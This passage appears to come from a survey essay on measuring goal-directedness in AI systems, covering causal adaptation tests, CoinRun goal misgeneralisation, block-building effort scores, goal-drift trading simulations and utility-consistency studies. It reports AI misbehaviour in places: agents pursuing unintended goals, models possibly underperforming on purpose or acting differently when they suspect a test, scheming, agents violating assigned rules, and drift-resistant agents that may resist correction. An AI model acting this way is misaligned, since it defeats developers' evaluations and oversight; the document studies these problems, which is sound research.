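| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |

In the first row, the two mice behave identically, so watching them could not tell them apart. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would give both the full score of 0.69 for getting cheese. In the second row, the tester has changed only where the cheese usually is, and the cheese-seeker switches sides. In the third, she has changed only the ice, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and the cheese-seeker switches again.

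The last row shows why the procedure changes only one mechanism at a time. A tester who reversed the ice and the cheese together would see the cheese-seeker keep going right and might mistake this for habit. Small changes can also mislead. The advantage of choosing right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so lowering the cheese probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves right as the better choice, and even a perfectly calculating mouse has no reason to switch.

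The tester now knows that the mouse's rule depends on both the ice and the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants the cheese or simply likes standing on the right-hand square. To find out, she breaks the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, and then changes the ice again. A mouse that wants cheese no longer adapts to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. This shows that it cared about position only as a means of getting cheese.

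The tester also has to check that the mouse adapts *because of* what its choice achieves. A toy mouse with an iron nose would turn towards cheese on a magnet wherever the cheese moved, but only because the magnet pulls it. So the tester cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, then moves the cheese again. A cheese-seeking mouse that knows its choices have no effect has no reason to change its rule, while the toy keeps turning towards the magnet. If a variable's rule passes this check, the procedure labels that variable a decision and the variable its rule depends on a utility. In this example, the turn is the decision, the cheese is the utility, and the position is neither.

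Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer if the agents choose optimally after every change and don't switch between equally good rules for no reason, and if the tester can set each mechanism to any rule. Under weaker conditions, the procedure will still find the decisions but may also report decisions that aren't there. The proof also requires the decisions and utilities of separate agents to form separate groups. If a person and a robot work towards the same utility, the procedure reports one agent instead of two.

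### Choosing the variables

To apply this approach to a large model, someone must first specify the variables and label each one by hand as object-level or mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues list this among the approach's drawbacks. They add that the approach gives only a yes-or-no answer. A mouse that needs ten runs to adapt would get the same answer as one that needs ten thousand.

What counts as a goal depends on which variables the tester includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines the finished thermometer, which determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility, or goal. If the tester leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. Similarly, a tester who left sales out of a model of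 a sales program might conclude that the program pursued long conversations for their own sake.

Dividing a system into parts can hide a goal too. Some reinforcement learning systems contain an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. If we hold the critic's estimates fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in the world. The critic is trained only to make accurate estimates. But together they push the world towards states with high reward, and Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst would miss this if their diagram treated the actor as a mere mechanism.

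This kind of testing can also require a very large number of experiments. The basic procedure compares two settings of one variable while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for every combination of the others. With ten object-level variables, their ten mechanisms and only two settings for each, this could take almost 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, but these usually need further assumptions. For a language model, it also isn't clear what some of the experiments would be. For example, to change the mechanism behind "the reader changes her mind", a tester would have to change how readers respond to arguments.

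### Who has to adapt?

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about such a heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the agent is the thermostat together with the process that created it, not the thermostat alone.

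Under the test in "Discovering Agents", most systems that come out of reinforcement learning are not agents on their own. Once training ends, the policy no longer changes, so it can't adapt if its actions start to have different consequences. Training it again under the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the system passes the test only if the training process is counted as part of it. The paper presents this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

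Testing a large model this way would mean retraining it for every change of mechanism. That would be prohibitively expensive, and the result might not be useful. The program that plays noughts and crosses from a table would also pass, because its makers would have given it a different table if they had reversed the rules. Almost anything that people design or train for a purpose passes if the tester counts the process of making it. The developer wants to know about the finished system, which usually fails when tested on its own.

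Language models complicate this because they can adapt within a conversation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reports tests of whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model, behaves differently once an outcome is guaranteed. In one case, GPT-4 told a user to seek medical attention, but changed its reply when the user was going to do so anyway. In another, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana" and told that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on once it had succeeded. When the user instead said "apple", it kept trying to get them to say "banana".

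The grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* include a similar comparison. Without any retraining, the model picked up the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, and usually left it alone when there was no door.

A finished model like GPT-4 passes this test, at least for the outcomes in these examples, if we treat the model and its instructions together as the system and ask whether its behaviour in the rest of the conversation depends on what it has learned about consequences. This seems fairer than testing the model's policy alone. Strictly speaking, that policy is a fixed rule that maps all the text so far to the next words, and news that a door has gone is one more input to it. A driver who hears that a road is closed and takes another one is also using the same brain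 as before. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt when suitably informed, and a sentence is often enough to inform them.

GPT-4's pass is fairly weak evidence of a goal, though. *The Reasons that Agents Act* concedes that, on one view, its definition wrongly ascribes an intention to GPT-4, and that the change to the prompt may subtly affect the model's goals as well as its beliefs. A model might also produce the right reaction without any regard for the outcome, because it has seen many stories in which people stop looking for keys once the door is open. A tester can make this less likely by inventing consequences that the training text is unlikely to cover, such as a grid where "left" moves the player up. In the "banana" case, the goal came from the prompt, so the result shows that GPT-4 can take on a goal, not that it already had one. The medical case is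 closer to what a developer fears, since the tendency came from training.

### Two policies that agree until the coin moves

Training can leave a policy's goal undetermined, just as the first row of the mouse table does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

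Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour and reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

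A success rate alone may not show whether a network is seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a network with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels. The network didn't seek out the coin, and got it mostly because the coin was on its way. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained network's small advantage could come from better dodging.

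The network might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times and carried on through every time. The critic in the same system had learned something else, and gave its highest estimates just before the wall. In another experiment, they trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The developers could not have known from the training whether they were rewarding a colour or a shape.

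More varied training helps, but the amount of variety needed seems to depend on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. In a maze where the cheese was always near the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues' network kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

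These networks are a difficult case for the adaptation test. Their policies no longer changed after training, so by Kenton and colleagues' standard they would generally not count as agents. Yet the CoinRun network was good at reaching a place its developers didn't want it to go. When Langosco and colleagues applied the agents-and-devices calculation to policies in a small grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old position was an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. A developer who tested only whether the finished CoinRun network could adapt to new consequences might conclude that it had no goals, and then find it competently pursuing the wrong thing.

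### How far one environment constrains the next

The coin experiments do not show how much a developer could work out in advance from behaviour in training alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this exactly for an idealised system, under assumptions that favour the observer. The system acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and always takes the action with the best expected result according to that model. The model is correct about what each action does in the training environment. The observer can see what the system is trying to achieve, and has enough data to know how often each action leads to each result.

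Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, whom nobody can tell apart, and each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels. Some patients then start taking a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1 in everyone who takes it. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training, and which would work with the second drug according to two models the AI might have.

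| Type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | level 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | level 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | level 0 | neither | B | A |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. In training, B helps 60% of patients and A helps 40%, so the AI prefers B under both models. With the second drug, B helps 80% of patients and A helps 20% under model 1, while A helps 80% and B helps 40% under model 2. An observer who has watched the AI treat a million patients in training still can't predict which treatment it will choose with the second drug.

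The arithmetic behind this is simple. The data show what happens at level 1 only for types 1 and 4, who were there already. Among them B helps an extra 20% of all patients. For the other 60% the AI could believe anything, so B's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. In a case like this one, where the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A only if

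P_B(level 1 and cured) − P_A(level 1 and cured) > 1 − P(level 1).

Here the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. If 80% of patients had already been at level 1, and B cured all of them while A cured half, the sides would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the observer could rule A out. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever their condition fails for every action, some models fit all the data but lead to different choices, so better statistics can't help.

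The results become less informative as the assumptions weaken. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the range in the example widens to between −55 and +88 points. If the AI is pursuing a proxy that agrees with a good outcome at least 90% of the time, the range is −64 to +82 points. Behaviour gives no information about the choice if there is no known link between the proxy and the outcome, or if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what.

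Watching the system in several environments narrows the range. This is a good reason to run tests that change the consequences of actions, since each change supplies data that ordinary use wouldn't. But behaviour can't answer every question. Bellot and colleagues show, for example, that it can never establish whether a system believes its decision would have served a patient equally well if she had belonged to a different group.

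### What a developer could use today

The adaptation test is most useful when a developer already suspects a particular goal and can simulate its consequences. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender whose designers want it not to manipulate users' opinions. An earlier proposal was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that changing users' opinions would not increase its reward. But if the user model is trained on past click data, it already reflects how people change after seeing recommendations. If people's opinions shifted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the trained policy. The supposedly safe design would still influence users in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues found this by reasoning about a diagram, but a company with simulated users could run the experiment.

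A clear reaction in such an experiment would be good evidence that the recommender, or at least the process that trained it, is working towards changing opinions. If the recommendations stayed the same, the developer would have to rule out several explanations. The change might have been too small to matter, or the system might not have detected it. The finished policy might be unable to adapt but still do harm, as in CoinRun. A capable system that suspected a test might also keep its behaviour the same on purpose.

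As with maximum entropy goal-directedness, a negative result would cover only the outcome a developer had thought to test. Bellot and colleagues' result means that if she can't describe a deployment beforehand, she couldn't rule out any action there from past behaviour alone, even if the system were perfectly rational and she knew its goal exactly.

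## Testing whether language models use their abilities for a given goal

Neither maximum entropy goal-directedness nor the adaptation test can distinguish a system that is unable to bring about an outcome from one that isn't trying very hard. Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities towards a goal it is given. By this definition, a weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed, unlike a strong model that does a careless job.

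### Effort relative to ability

The measure needs three averages: the model's actual result on a task, the result of acting at random, and the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Then

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

A model that performs at chance level scores 0, and one that fully uses its abilities scores 1. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

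Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 6, 7, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and picking two blocks at random gives 15.5 cm on average. One model is good at measuring blocks and would average 17.8 cm if it measured as well as it can, but its towers average 17 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random picking out of a possible 2.3 cm, so its score is about 0.65. A second model measures badly and averages 16.5 cm, the most its measuring ability allows. It scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

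The "full use" figure is the hard one to get, because nobody can observe what a model would have done if it had tried harder. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into smaller ones, testing the model on each separately, and calculating how well it would do on the whole task if it handled each part as well as it did in those tests.

### The block world

The tests take place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives one command at a time, such as picking up a block or stacking it on another. It can also measure a block, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions mention the noise and suggest measuring more than once.

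If a model measures a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each, it will put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. If it measures each block ten times, the error rate falls to about 1%.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
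| Plan and Execute | Build the two equal towers as well as choosing them | The Cognitive Effort abilities, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Choose and build the two equal towers without knowing the heights | All five abilities |

Cognitive Effort takes some patience because five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways, and the model should consider them all. In Plan and Execute, the environment has a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one, and a 20% chance of inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage into its own reply.

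To simulate full use in Information Gathering, the researchers first ask the model many times only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then take the real heights from a run of the larger task and add a randomly drawn error to each. With blocks of 6, 7, 8 and 10 cm and errors of −0.4, +0.9, −0.3 and +0.2, the estimates are 5.6, 7.9, 7.7 and 10.2. A model with these estimates would stack the second and fourth blocks and get 17 cm, 1 cm shorter than the best tower. The "full use" figure is the average over 10,000 such draws. The simulations for the other tasks are similar, but also account for arrangements a model might fail to think of and mistakes it might make in building.

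### Eight models and their unmeasured blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

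Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short of fully using their abilities on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was small enough to be chance. Most of the other models fell clearly short on at least one task. Several fully used their abilities on Cognitive Effort but fell short on other tasks.

The Plan and Execute task shows how the score differs from ordinary performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as they did when building was all they had to do. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower.

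The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. Three of the readings were above 10 cm, which is higher than any block can be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built a poor arrangement without doing so.

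Models might do worse on the full task simply because they get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks and on two further tests of persistence. One measured how high a model built after its planned 15-block tower collapsed partway through. The other counted how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time. Some Gemini models did not fit the order on these tests, and the weaker models sometimes repeated a measurement because they were stuck in a loop, so a high count did not always show persistence.

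Instructions changed the results only somewhat. On the Information Gathering task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did not do as well as its measuring ability predicted.

### How good is the estimate of full ability?

The calculation assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks, which is doubtful. In one measuring test, Gemini 1.5 Flash could take unlimited readings but stopped after three and gave an answer that was 0.2 cm off. The "full use" figure is therefore closer to how a model performs when it has only one thing to do than to the best it can do, and a model that was equally careless with every task would score 1.

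Everitt and colleagues recognise this and answer that if the small tasks demanded just as much effort, models would not have fallen short on the larger ones. This is a reasonable defence for the models that fell short, but it doesn't help with those that scored near 1, which may be using all of their ability or the same reduced share of it on every task.

A low score can also be misleading if a model doesn't understand how the small tasks fit together. Judging from the transcripts, the models nearly always understood this, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

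The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa raised a different problem in *GDM paper*, a short commentary on the evaluation (GDM is Google DeepMind). By his reading, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 95%, and GPT-4 scored above 70%. Later models would have almost no room to score higher, so the test couldn't show whether they were more goal-directed. The evaluation paper emphasises that most models fell short of 100%. Both descriptions can be true, but Kwa's matters more for tracking goal-directedness over time.

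Some of this ceiling is built into the definition, since no model can use more than all of its ability. But a model that uses all of its ability in a world of five blocks may not do so on a week-long project. Harder tasks would help, but the method works only for tasks that can be divided into parts whose results predict the result of the whole, and few week-long projects can be divided this way.

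Kwa also suspects that *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate, needs a different kind of goal-directedness that has more to do with instrumental reasoning. This seems right, because a model could measure every block twenty times without working out that passing a safety test would help it do something else later. He thinks the measure could still help detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. This would work only if they underperformed more on the large tasks than on the small ones.

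### Goals that nobody put in the prompt

Every score in the block world measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that the researchers wrote into the prompt. A model with no goals of its own that followed instructions conscientiously would score close to 1. A model that had acquired a goal in training might also do so, if building good towers served that goal or didn't interfere with it. A developer who wants a system without goals therefore can't use a high or low score to judge whether a model has goals of its own.

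A low score may even be a sign of another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring each block many times. If that is why the models stopped measuring, they were balancing two goals rather than failing to pursue one. The block tests can't show which explanation is right.

It would be hard to extend the method to acquired goals. Researchers would first have to name the goal, as with maximum entropy goal-directedness. They would then have to estimate the model's ability to achieve it, which in the block world meant asking the model to do each part. If the suspected goal were to avoid being replaced, they would have to ask the model to show how well it could do that, and a model that had this goal would have a reason to do badly.

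Researchers disagree about how much tests of goals given in a prompt can reveal about goals acquired in training. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an interim research report from 2024, tested how well GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o made money in simulated negotiations and business decisions. A commenter replied that he would rather know whether models have goals after realistic training, and that putting a goal in the prompt artificially creates the thing one hopes to study. The researchers answered that a model able to pursue its own goals should also be able to pursue prompted ones, because developers train models to follow instructions. They conceded that their tests would have a major limitation if this was wrong.

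Their argument supports using such tests to find out whether a model is competent enough to pursue a goal for long, but not whether it has a goal. The report's results also show acquired tendencies interfering with the goal given in the prompt. GPT-4o did unusually badly when the most profitable choice was illegal or against the company's values, possibly because it was trained to avoid harm.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

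Members of the same group then studied whether a model keeps a goal it has been given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. In the experiments, agents managed a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal but did not directly instruct it to change goals.

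The main score, drift, measures how much less of its budget an agent puts into stocks that suit its goal when it is under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. The researchers averaged drift over 20 pairs of runs and counted any increase in the share as zero.

The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. Drift fell greatly in every model when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the alternative.

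Some of this drift may not have been a failure. A human fund manager whose clients kept writing to complain about pollution might reasonably conclude that they wanted something besides profit. The emails that worked best appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives, and that the proposed measures are at an early stage and not standardised.

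Low drift can be just as ambiguous. An agent can keep buying low-emission stocks by copying what it did last quarter, without considering emissions. Arike and colleagues dealt with this by telling some agents to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch back when the fund reached a certain size. An agent that only copied its earlier trades would keep pursuing profit after that point.

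This was much harder for most of the models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). In the hardest conditions, though, it was slightly slow to sell the wrong stocks it already owned. The other models were also better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones.

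To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly disappeared, so distance from the instruction alone did not explain it. They then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its past replies and actions with random text. Drift increased with the amount of random text, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. This suggests that the models were imitating the text in their context, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

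### Later models and inherited drift

Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well in it. Later results supported this advice. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation on newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, all of these showed practically no drift over 30 quarters.

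The researchers then had GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, in which it drifted from its assigned goal, and gave its full history to newer models, each of which managed the fund for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited history also included 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to it. The others typically put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

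Keeping a goal is not a single trait, even when the goal is stated in the prompt. Menon and colleagues tested whether the models that drift less are those that give more weight to the system prompt. After the system prompt, they gave each model a user message that demanded the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had drifted easily in other tests. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better in several of those tests.

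The researchers also built a simulated emergency room and gave the agent the goal of putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal. The drift score counts this as a success, but many people would have preferred the models to drift. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction.

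As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the block-building evaluation or the trading simulation on models released in 2026. The newest models in the goal-drift studies date from 2025, and those in the block-building evaluation are older. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The block-building results are especially dated because that evaluation did not include reasoning models.

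### Drift towards what training instilled

Goal-drift tests can also provide some evidence about acquired tendencies, if researchers apply pressure in both directions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI. Each agent handled 12 programming requests in a row under a standing rule. In one experiment, the rule was to skip a security check to make the program faster, and comments in the code gave reasons to prioritize security. In the reverse experiment, the rule required the check, and the comments gave reasons to prioritize speed. An agent that merely gave in to whatever it had read most recently would break both rules about equally often.

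When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violating the rule in every run by the ninth request, but it showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security. In a similar experiment on personal data, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted towards anonymising the data against instructions, but rarely the other way. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy and told the user it was exporting records "without anonymization" to preserve the data.

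Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values more strongly than others, and that someone able to edit the code could exploit this by inventing a security worry. But the comments on the two sides may not have been equally persuasive, a doubt Arike and colleagues also raised about their own news articles and emails. Saebo and colleagues also tested only three pairs of values, with ten runs of each version.

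Even if the asymmetry is real, it may not come from a goal. A model with the goal of keeping users' data private would protect it by any means available. The violation score depended only on a parameter called "anonymize", so a model that had only learned to set it to true could get the same score. The researchers also used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for explicitly intentional violations, but an intentional violation doesn't show that the agent would protect privacy by other means.

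## Testing by consistency of preferences and errors

Most of the tests so far require a developer to name a goal before looking for it. Another approach is to look for consistency. Someone who wants something in particular usually makes choices that fit together, and if she wants the wrong thing, her errors tend to go in the same direction. If AI systems are like this, a developer could treat consistency as a sign of goals without knowing what the goals are.

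Two studies of consistency in language models seem to disagree. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models have more consistent preferences. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models' errors become less consistent the longer they work, and that making models larger doesn't reliably help.

### Horses, kayaks and forced choices

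Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders. They used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about, because 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs.

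They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the function gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, as if the model's opinion of a kayak varied a little from one question to the next. The predicted probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

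where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the averages are equal, the prediction is 50%.

Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak 0 and ten dollars −1, each with a spread of 1. The middle column of the table shows how often a model with this utility function would make each choice. The last column shows the same for a model whose preferences are circular.

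| Choice | Consistent model | Cyclic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse over kayak | 76% | 76% |
| Kayak over $10 | 76% | 76% |
| Horse over $10 | 92% | 24% |

No utility function of this kind can reproduce all three choices in the last column. If the horse's average is higher than the kayak's, and the kayak's is higher than that of ten dollars, then the horse's must also be higher than that of ten dollars.

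Mazeika and colleagues tested the function on choices they had not used to fit it, and counted how often the outcome with the higher average utility was the one the model usually picked. Someone who knew the spreads and had seen only the first two rows of the table would predict 92% for the third row, which is right for the consistent model and badly wrong for the cyclic one. A model can therefore fail this test, whereas a utility function that just lists what a device does can be written for any device.

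The fit improved steadily across 23 models with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They also measured how often three choices formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Even the consistent model in the table would produce one about 10% of the time with a single answer per pair, because its answers are noisy. The figure was below 1% in the largest models, so they must have been decisive as well as consistent.

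The larger models' answers had other features of a utility maximiser's preferences. The utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The models also tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But a system can fit a utility function well without having values. For example, a program that always chose the shorter description wouldn't want anything, yet its choices would contain no cycles (apart from ties) and would fit a utility function almost perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues can rule out a program this crude, because GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions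 into six other languages.

Consistent preferences could also come from a program that estimates how much people would generally approve of each outcome, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Such a program would answer consistently in every language but have no tendency to bring any outcome about. Different models' rankings also became more similar as the models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. The same result would occur if the models had similar estimates of what people approve of.

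The most relevant experiment for a developer therefore tested whether the rankings predict anything besides answers to forced choices. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking carries over to a different kind of question, but much weaker evidence of how the models would act.

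### What happens when "no preference" is an option

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as it had in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer every time.

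Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 survey questions about values. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters, and some of the results changed considerably when the models were asked for reasons before the rating.

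No one seems to have replied directly to these experiments, but *Utility Engineering* already answers part of the criticism in its appendices. Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording, spelling and labels of the options, and put the questions in the middle of long programming tasks. The rankings produced by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed very little.

They also explain the effect of option order. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 on offer it always chose the money, and with $1,000 it always chose the car. Always answering "A" therefore seems to express indifference when the model has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50% preference, and the utility functions fitted much better after this correction.

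This is a good answer about the car, but it makes the result about countries more puzzling. If GPT-4o was indifferent between lives in different countries, it could have answered "A" in both orders there too, and the averaging would have revealed this. Instead, it showed a definite ranking, but only when it had to choose. It may have learned to say that all lives are equal whenever it can. Or the ranking may be only a tie-breaker, just as an aunt might always name the older niece when pressed for a favourite but give both the same presents.

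But a tie-breaker wouldn't explain an exchange rate of ten lives to one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings for each country and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't settle how GPT-4o would choose between one life and nine. They also say their work doesn't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. The safest conclusion is that developers shouldn't trust a preference that appears in only one format.

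Forced choices also can't distinguish equally good outcomes from outcomes that can't be compared. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises this as a general problem with utility functions, which don't allow for the possibility that some values have no common scale.

### The same mistake or a different one

The theory behind *The Hot Mess of AI* comes from an essay by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). In the usual story about an AI that covers the Earth in paperclip factories, everything the AI does serves one goal. Sohl-Dickstein called this "supercoherence" and argued that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess" by comparison. He had one group of people rank various animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less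 coherent.

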